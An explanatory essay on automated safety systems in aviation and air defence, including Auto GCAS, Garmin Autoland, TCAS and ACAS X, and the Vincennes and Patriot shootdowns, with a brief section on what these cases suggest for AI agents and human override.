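Acting at the last moment also makes sense under the rule that compares a machine's mistakes with the loss from waiting. Waiting does no harm while the pilot can still recover, and each moment without a pull-up makes it more likely that the pilot won't make one. By the end of the window, the evidence is as good as it will get, and waiting any longer would lose the aircraft and the pilot's life. Acting this late leaves a very thin margin. A wrong height on the map or a slow response from the controls can use it up, and the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of such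 accidents rather than all of them.

The principle only works if a machine can calculate the deadline. It can do so for a diving aircraft using physics, but a commander at a house fire has no comparable figure for when the floor will give way.

### Whether the pilot can say no

Pilots are adamant about having the final say over their aircraft, so the test team on an early version let them override the recovery at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Skoog as saying that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below the minimum height, and that the team changed its mind after extensive tests and talks with F-22 test pilots. Some fighter pilots had reached the same conclusion. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog recalls them reasoning that a pilot with a split second left has obviously misunderstood the situation, and telling him, "Take me out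 of the loop." The flight control engineers were harder to persuade because nobody had done this before.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system in service, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that pilots can override it. Pilots can also switch the whole system off. The override gives them a veto, but an alert pilot has very little time to use it and an unconscious one can't use it at all. The important decision is whether to leave the system on, which the pilot can make early and with a clear head.

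Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them will fly more aggressively, and might use the arrows on the display to judge how close to the ground they can get. Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who directed F-35 testing, similarly warned pilots in AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* to fly as if the system weren't there.

### Thirty years of tests

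*Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* (Cragg, 2009) reports that development of the ground collision avoidance system began in 1984. By the time of Skoog's 2009 briefing, more than 40 pilots had flown over 2,500 automatic recoveries in an experimental F-16, and the system had saved that aircraft from a real crash in 1995. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 additional recoveries in the next series of tests.

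In that series, the team simulated every run before anyone flew it. Crews then aimed at flat ground or a mountain near Edwards. At first, the recovery could have started at least four seconds late and still cleared the ground. For selected runs the team cut this margin to three seconds, then two, then one and a half, stopping earlier if the crew didn't want to go further. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives up to vertical, and upside-down flight, which is more thorough testing than most emergency systems allow.

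Such care delayed the system, and people died in crashes it could have prevented. Skoog counted seven of these crashes, with five deaths, since the start of the project. In 2001, Major Aaron George, a test pilot from the squadron that later proved the system, flew into the ground in an aircraft without it, and both he and the photographer with him died. The Air Force first put Auto GCAS into service in late 2014. Waiting can lead to deaths in the years before a system enters service as well as in the seconds before it acts.

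### How many it has saved

In July 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. The latest official total appears to date from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin's page also lists 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots. The F-22 has one seat, so the combined total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

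But Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 cases as a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. As with any preventive system, it is hard to be sure that a disaster was coming. Late activation makes this easier to judge, because the flight data show an aircraft with hardly any time left, but the data can't show whether the pilot was about to pull up anyway. The FAA VAIL guide provides separate evidence that avoids this difficulty, reporting that F-16s with the system have had no accidents of this kind since it was introduced.

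After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up its version of the ground collision avoidance system, and both sides are now testing the software, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026). Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will begin to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Engineers have also built a companion system that avoids collisions with other aircraft, which are moving and have their own pilots.

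### An empty-handed landing in Colorado

Autoland, a system from the avionics company Garmin, takes over for much longer and can land an aircraft after its pilot has passed out. A 1999 accident inspired it. A Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, flew on for nearly four hours with nobody responding to the radio, and crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Phil Straub, then a software engineer at Garmin and now an executive there, told the aviation news service The Air Current that the accident had haunted him.

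Anyone on board can start Autoland with one button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts or the cabin loses pressure. It first keeps the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it chooses an airport from data that include runway size, wind and rain. It then flies a GPS approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Along the way, it broadcasts its planned actions in a synthetic voice. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and achieved a fully automatic landing nearly two years later. The FAA first certified the system in 2020.

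Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

On the tower's frequency, the synthetic voice gave the aircraft's call sign and position and announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing. Controllers cleared the airspace. Shortly before touchdown, one told the King Air that if anybody could hear, it could land on any runway. It landed safely about 36 minutes after take-off. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, citing flight-tracking data and a fire-service video, reports that two people with backpacks climbed out as fire engines approached,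 with the propellers still turning, and walked over to talk to a firefighter.

The pilots were conscious throughout. Autoland had started because the cabin lost pressure, which often knocks people out, and its radio message wrongly reported that the pilots were incapacitated.

### For and against the crew

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended its pilots in a statement quoted at length in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The pilots were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland is all-or-nothing, so they couldn't keep some of its functions and fly the rest themselves. They chose to leave it on, monitored it and stood ready to take over.

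The Learjet crash gives another reason to leave Autoland on. Investigators never established why that crew didn't get the oxygen they needed. A pilot whose mask is failing may not notice in time, and Autoland protects against this second failure, which the crew can't rule out. American rules also let the pilot in command deviate from any regulation as far as an emergency requires.

The critics start from the flight manual, which restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The restriction is there for safety. Systems that land airliners in thick fog need two or three copies of key equipment, and the target for airliners is no more than one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that its system didn't need to meet the same standards, because an aircraft with an incapacitated pilot would probably crash without it, and regulators broadly agreed. Straub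 wouldn't tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

Suppose Autoland failed in one landing out of a hundred, a figure invented for illustration. For passengers with an unconscious pilot, using it would raise the chance of survival from near zero to 99%. For two healthy pilots on an ordinary day, it would be far more dangerous than landing the plane themselves. The crew over Colorado were between these cases, because they were fit to fly but had an unexplained failure in bad weather. Nobody has published an error rate for pilots in that position, or for Autoland.

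Some of the criticism concerns the effects on other people. In comments on Niles's article *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over*, pilots complained that a false report of incapacitation had tied up controllers and rescue crews, and that two able pilots could at least have taxied off the runway. The tower expected the airport to stay closed for 30 to 60 minutes. The design deserves much of the blame for the crew's limited radio contact, though. A nearby pilot heard one of the crew explain that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else added that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland.

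An anonymous reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* objected to the route Autoland chose. Without cabin pressure, the priority is to descend to thicker air, and he argued that the ground is lower west of Aspen. Autoland instead flew the aircraft north-east across the mountains and, by his account, held it at 18,000 feet for ten minutes. AOPA's tracking data do show the north-east turn and level flight at 18,000 feet over high ground. If he is right that a western route was better, the crew's masks made up for a weakness in Autoland's choice of route.

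The decision to keep Autoland on through the descent seems defensible given what the crew knew. The landing itself would be easier to defend if they had known more about the system. The manual describes Autoland only in outline and doesn't mention that it can't break off a landing and try again.

The FAA opened an investigation, and so did the National Transportation Safety Board, according to the headline of AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Neither appears to have published any findings. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the Colorado landing was still the system's only recorded activation in a real emergency as of October 2026. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still get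 through one emergency half the time. Nearly all the evidence for Autoland's reliability therefore comes from tests.

### Taking back control

| | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Time in control | Seconds | About a quarter of an hour or more over Colorado |
| What it must know | The aircraft's motion and performance, and the height of the ground | All that, plus weather, runways and how to land on one |
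| What a pilot needs to take over | To be awake and know which way is up | To know where the aircraft is, what it will do next and what controllers believe |

The longer a machine holds control, the more the pilot has to catch up on. An F-16 pilot gets the aircraft back wings level and climbing, with little to work out. The King Air crew could easily have disconnected Autoland at any moment, but they would then have been flying by hand through icy cloud towards an airport they hadn't picked, and would have had to explain to controllers that nobody was incapacitated. Garmin had designed the displays mainly for passengers, and tried to keep frightened people from touching the controls.

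The pilots remain responsible in the meantime. The Air Current judges that if the landing had gone wrong, they would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. For Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for whole flights, the design question is what information and abilities a person must have before others can fairly hold them accountable.

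### What follows for AI agents

Neither aircraft system uses a language model. Engineers specified the manoeuvres, and the same inputs produce the same response. An AI agent that repairs a computer network chooses from a far wider range of actions, and no set of tests could cover them all, so the 15 aircraft that Auto GCAS has saved are no evidence that such an agent would be reliable. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes research that comes closer to that question. The AI on the X-62, a modified F-16, used infrared data to steer towards a live target aircraft, which can turn away, unlike a mountain.

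The record shows that people will let a machine act without their approval, even fighter pilots, who are protective of their authority. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the rarity of false alarms did most to win their trust. The sample is small, and Skoog is one of the study's authors, but the finding fits the years of work that went into the nuisance budget. A needless pull-up also does limited damage, typically spoiling an attack run. An agent that needlessly shuts down a hospital's network could do much more, so its designers can't assume that people will tolerate the same rate of mistakes.

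The mistake in Autoland's radio message is easier to avoid. The system had detected a loss of cabin pressure, but it announced that the pilots were incapacitated. If it had reported the pressure loss and said that the pilots' condition was unknown, controllers would still have cleared the runway, and they would have had a reason to keep trying to reach the pilots by radio.

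## The Überlingen collision and the warning system designed in simulation

When two aircraft are on a collision course, either crew may be about to change direction, so the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) carried by large airliners has to find manoeuvres that work for both aircraft at once. Unlike the fighters' ground collision system, TCAS usually leaves the flying to the pilots. A synthetic voice announces "climb" or "descend", and the pilots carry out the manoeuvre.

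The United States developed TCAS after a series of mid-air collisions. One over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people, one over San Diego in 1978 killed 144, and one over Los Angeles in 1986 killed 82. Congress made the system compulsory for airlines in 1987. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate in 1970. Better air traffic surveillance accounts for part of the drop.

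### How TCAS chooses a direction

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, finds its direction with the antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. It then uses the distance and closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. For example, two airliners seven nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 36 seconds.

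The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives the warning times for TCAS. At normal cruising heights, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", which despite its name is an instruction to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent. Both warnings come later at lower altitudes.

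To choose the instruction, the computer models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the first computer to detect the threat sends its choice to the second, which chooses the opposite direction. If both choose at once and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its instruction.

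### Fifty seconds over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots on board was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the collision from recordings. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

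Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft. One of the two on duty was resting, a practice managers had allowed for years, so the other was covering two workstations. The visual alarm that should have warned him of a conflict was unavailable during work on the system. He was also trying to arrange a delayed Airbus's landing at another airport, but the telephone system he was using didn't work. He had to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but he did so a minute late.

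At 21:34:42, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet quickly. The instructor commanding the flight ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. At 21:34:56, as the pilot pushed the nose down, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "climb, climb". At the same moment, the Boeing's TCAS announced "descend, descend", and the Boeing's captain began to comply within about two seconds.

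The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight and was sitting behind the commander, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the instructor replied, meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller, who had heard no answer to his first order, repeated it, and the discussion stopped. He also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

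At 21:35:10, the Boeing's TCAS instructed the crew to descend faster, and they complied. Nine seconds later they reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich, but the controller was dealing with the Airbus and didn't hear them. At 21:35:24, the Tupolev's TCAS announced "increase climb", and the copilot again pointed it out. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 52 of them children.

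### Why overriding half a plan was worse than overriding all of it

The controller's order could have worked. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS's plan could have worked too. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical distance between the aircraft as they crossed. The estimates are based on a standard response of 1,500 feet per minute for a crew that follows TCAS, except in the case that actually happened.

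| | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed | 1,400 feet | 700 feet |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered | Collision | 1,100 feet |

Only one of the four combinations ends in a collision. By descending, the Tupolev's crew moved into the space that TCAS had assigned to the Boeing, and the Boeing's crew had no way of knowing this. The Boeing's crew promptly followed the instruction to descend faster, which the BFU notes reduced the height difference between the aircraft.

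The Boeing's computer received the Tupolev's altitude throughout, so it had data showing that the Tupolev was descending. The software could also reverse an instruction, but only under several conditions, including that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The designers had set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust in the system. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, so the conditions were never met. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that reversing the Boeing's instruction would have prevented the collision.

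The controller had older information than either aircraft's TCAS computer. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He received no automatic notice that TCAS had issued instructions. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its height or path at night. The BFU concludes that a pilot in this position "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

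It is still easy to see why the instructor obeyed the controller. The investigators considered the crew highly qualified, but neither pilot flying the Tupolev had ever faced a real TCAS instruction, and their airline had no simulator to practise with. But they had followed controllers' orders throughout their careers. This looks like fractionated expertise, with the pilots' habitual response coming to mind in a situation where it was the wrong one.

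The rules didn't settle the matter either. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, along with looking out of the window, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction.

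### Which instruction comes first

Before the collision, in 2001, a Japan Airlines captain followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and nearly hit another of the airline's jets. After Überlingen, ICAO stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written from a pilot's point of view, notes that pilots trained on TCAS in the United States had always given it priority over controllers. Engineers also modified the TCAS software to handle encounters like the one over Überlingen.

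Pilots still often don't comply. The Air Current reports 2025 FAA figures showing that pilots follow 65% of instructions to climb and 70% of instructions to descend, and that they comply considerably less often near the ground. If the two crews in an encounter decided independently, both would comply about 46% of the time (0.65 × 0.70).

The danger is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that most TCAS instructions in the United States come during normal, safe flying. About half occur when two aircraft are deliberately passing 500 feet apart in good visibility. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may reasonably think the instruction is unnecessary, and staying level is much less dangerous than maneuvering against the instruction. But needless instructions give pilots practice in ignoring the system.

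Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself. On an ordinary airliner the pilot has to fly it, which in practice means approving it, even though the rules leave very little room to refuse. With the Airbus option, the autopilot acts unless the pilot overrides it. This removes slow and mistaken responses on that aircraft, but it can't make the other aircraft's crew comply.

### Designing ACAS X from costs

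TCAS chooses its instructions using a large set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working with the FAA, developed the successor to TCAS, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The designers specified what they wanted to avoid and let a computer work out the best action, instead of writing rules for each situation.

They assigned a very large cost to a near collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. They then described the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the cost of each such move. A state here includes the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and there may be as many as 10 million states.

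The computer finds the best action in each state by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would collide, where the penalties are known. The calculation covers more possible sequences of events than there are particles in the universe, but in 2012 it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table of penalties. In flight, the system's sensors are imperfect, so once a second it estimates the probability of each state and uses the table to find the action with the lowest expected penalty.

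In the method that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, the computer calculates these tables from probabilities and penalties that people specify, so engineers can inspect and change those assumptions. The Air Current, however, describes the tables as the product of machine learning.

### A small example

Suppose that two aircraft will cross in 20 seconds, and that the system can issue an instruction to one of them now and once more in 10 seconds. Heights come in whole levels, and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level when they cross. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 5 for each instruction. Without an instruction, the aircraft stays on its level half the time and is otherwise equally likely to drift up or down one level. With an instruction, it moves one level in the right direction 90% of the time and otherwise stays put. These numbers are invented, and a real system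 would penalize a collision far more heavily relative to an instruction.

The calculation starts at 10 seconds. If the aircraft are on the same level, waiting gives a 50% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 50. An instruction is better because its penalty of 5 and the remaining 10% chance of collision add up to an expected penalty of 15. If the aircraft are one level apart, the expected penalty is 25 for waiting and only 5 for an instruction to move away. If they are two levels apart, they can't collide, so waiting has no penalty.

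The best costs at 10 seconds are therefore 15, 5 and 0, and the computer uses them to work out the costs at 20 seconds. For aircraft on the same level:

- waiting costs 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10
- an instruction costs 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 11

| Time left | Levels apart | Cost of waiting | Cost of an instruction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 | 50 | 15 | Instruct |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 25 | 5 | Instruct |
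| 10 seconds | 2 | 0 | 5 | Wait |
| 20 seconds | 0 | 10 | 11 | Wait |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 6.25 | 5.5 | Instruct |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 1.25 | 5 | Wait |

At 20 seconds, the system waits if the aircraft are on the same level but not if they are one level apart. Aircraft on the same level may drift apart, and the system will probably need to issue an instruction at 10 seconds whatever it does at 20. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of their own logic. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS doesn't wait in this way.

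The best choice also depends on how reliably pilots follow instructions. If they do so only 70% of the time, the penalty at 10 seconds for aircraft on the same level rises from 15 to 35. At 20 seconds, the penalty is then 20 for waiting and 19 for giving an instruction, so the system should act early. An early version of the real logic was built on the assumption that pilots always respond in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots don't behave as modeled, and they extend the method to uncertain responses. The Überlingen collision exposed this problem, and ACAS X accounts for it before takeoff.

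### How it performed in simulation

Real near collisions are too rare to test a system on, so Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models of how aircraft meet. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe one based on 427,367 encounters recorded at 134 radar sites. A simulation generates an encounter from the model, adds sensor errors, lets the system issue its instructions and records how close the aircraft come. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, says the tests have covered billions of virtual flight hours.

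In the 2012 simulations, TCAS left about 9.0% of the near-collision risk that aircraft would face with no system, while ACAS X left about 4.8%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall. When engineers replayed real traffic around New York, the number of instructions fell by half.

ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, issuing 38% more instructions than TCAS. Its logic was optimal only for the situations in the model used to compute its table, and the designers had left these approaches out because aircraft flying side by side towards two runways pose little danger unless somebody makes a mistake. They later added a version, ACAS Xo, that lets crews suppress alerts for a neighbouring aircraft they can see while keeping full protection against all others.

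More recent estimates of the safety gain are smaller. The Air Current gives a 20% reduction in collision risk and 65% fewer nuisance alerts, while the FAA says only that ACAS X maintains an equivalent level of protection with fewer instructions. The reduction in alerts is therefore better established than the reduction in collisions. Fewer alerts could still improve safety indirectly if pilots take the remaining instructions more seriously, as some studies suggest they would.

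### Flight tests and the slow move into service

The FAA planned the first flight test for 2013. One of its aircraft would carry a prototype and fly prearranged encounters with other aircraft, some with TCAS and some without. The tests would check whether the logic worked as it had in simulation and whether crews found its instructions acceptable. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* (Ishara, 2026) reports that later FAA flights successfully demonstrated ACAS X on remotely piloted aircraft, which have no pilot on board to look out for traffic.

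The FAA approved a technical standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in 2022. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that Europe approved ACAS X for its airspace in March 2025 and that the system is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. But The Air Current reported in early 2026 that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial version. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and widespread use in the United States is probably still some way off.

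Pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board called for the system to be mandatory, and the House Transportation Committee (2026) proposed a bill requiring aircraft that must carry TCAS to upgrade. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), lawmakers announced a compromise in December 2026 that would require equipment to help pilots locate nearby aircraft, except on high-security missions.

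ACAS X might not have instructed the jet's crew to climb or descend either. The collision happened about 300 feet above the ground, and both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X withhold instructions below about 1,000 feet. Engineers set that limit decades ago, when transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in flight from one waiting on the runway. Newer transponders can, but the limit has not changed. Lowering it would help only if aircraft near the ground could climb fast enough to follow the instruction.

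## Missile defence: USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries of 2003

Airliners answer TCAS's radio queries because everyone on board wants to avoid a collision. Military crews send similar queries, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to identify the aircraft they are tracking. But an enemy has no reason to answer honestly, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can't answer at all. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misidentified an airliner that their radar was tracking correctly. In 2003 a US Patriot battery's computer misclassified a British jet, and the crew accepted the classification.

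### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what followed. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep its one working gun on the boats. Captain Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship's radar detected the airliner. Two missiles destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

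The ship's radar and weapons system, Aegis, could track many aircraft at once but couldn't tell what type they were. An operator queried the airliner's transponder and received a civilian reply and at least one reply on a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner hadn't sent the military reply, and the main radar system recorded only the civilian code. The operator had set his query to the distance of the airfield, and the setting didn't follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight.

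The crew had reason to expect an F-14. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft had left 27 minutes after any scheduled departure, was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. The previous year an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate Stark with missiles, and revised orders made clear that commanders didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

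### A climb that the crew reported as a descent

The airliner climbed throughout. The crew correctly reported its altitude to the captain until it was about 15 miles away. The petty officer relaying track information then began to report that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. He repeated this whenever there was a break on the ship's internal circuit, and by the end he was yelling. Three others also believed it was descending, though they may not have reached that belief independently.

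The senior air defence officer passed the report to the captain without looking at the screen in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain was following the gunboats on the large displays, which couldn't show altitude as it changed. He also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects. This amounts to a veto over people, and it left him dependent on what they told him.

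Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer's error was "scenario fulfillment". Once he was certain that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected data that didn't fit. In the recognition-primed model, an expert's expectations help to expose a misreading, as when the smoke at the plastics factory failed to turn white. But on Vincennes, the crew's expectations seem to have changed what they saw, so the aircraft's climb didn't alert them to their mistake.

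The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. When his air defence officer had wanted to fire at 20 miles, Rogers had held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Crowe may be right that a correct altitude wouldn't have saved the flight, but it would have removed the most alarming piece of evidence in the last half minute, when Rogers was deciding whether to fire.

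The error also spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor. The investigation contradicted him on both points.

### What the Navy did next

Crowe recommended redesigning the Aegis displays to separate crucial information from the rest, and Crist suggested a programme to measure how stress affects crews in simulated battles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

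The Navy also responded by starting a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Kahneman and Klein trace the first naturalistic decision making conference to the Navy's response, so the field, which is known for admiring experts, began partly because an expert crew failed.

### Two friendly jets in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

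The Tornado had just begun its descent when a symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was heading straight for the crew. The computer classified such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered the many models available worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.

The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it didn't have the codes for a simpler type that all coalition aircraft could answer. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and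 found no negligence.

The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but here the word means that the crew was largely cut off, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The computer classified the target and people launched the missile, so in this report's terms the crew had the power of approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that loose use of terms like "autonomous" can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy a weapon.

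On 2 April a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, instantly killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The AI Incident Database, which reproduces that article, records that the system misclassified his aircraft and that someone approved the shot.

### Why the final say did little

The Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, but that may include the missile's flight and time before the crew had to choose. Even a minute is longer than many of the fire commanders took to decide.

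The crew had little to check the computer against. They couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft on its way home. The missing IFF reply looked like separate confirmation, but the computer had already used it to classify the track, so a single broken transponder accounted for both pieces of evidence. If the symbol was right, the missile was heading for them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

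Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's flight path would soon have changed and the computer would have reclassified it. The Patriot crew couldn't have known this, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. But a designer could have worked out how long a battery can safely hold its fire while the evidence improves, just as the engineers of the fighters' ground collision system worked out how long it could wait for the pilot to act.

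In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Her counterexample, which also involves an F/A-18, is the catapult launch from a carrier. Under the flight manual, the pilot stays off the controls and watches, because the computer sets the climb more reliably. That launch is the same each time, and the computer doesn't have to judge which aircraft are friendly.

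### One alarm in eleven

Rare attacks cause the same false-alarm problem as other rare emergencies. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a classifier detects 99% of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Across 100,000 tracks, it would raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be true.

A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot at about ten harmless aircraft for each attacker. That would make sense only if letting an attacker through did at least ten times as much harm as shooting down a harmless aircraft. A cruiser's crew of a few hundred is less than ten times the number of people on Flight 655.

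A second, equally accurate check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, because about 91% of the tracks that fail both are then hostile. If both checks rely on the same broken transponder, the figure may hardly rise above 9%.

The share of real alarms also depends heavily on how many attackers there are:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
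| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

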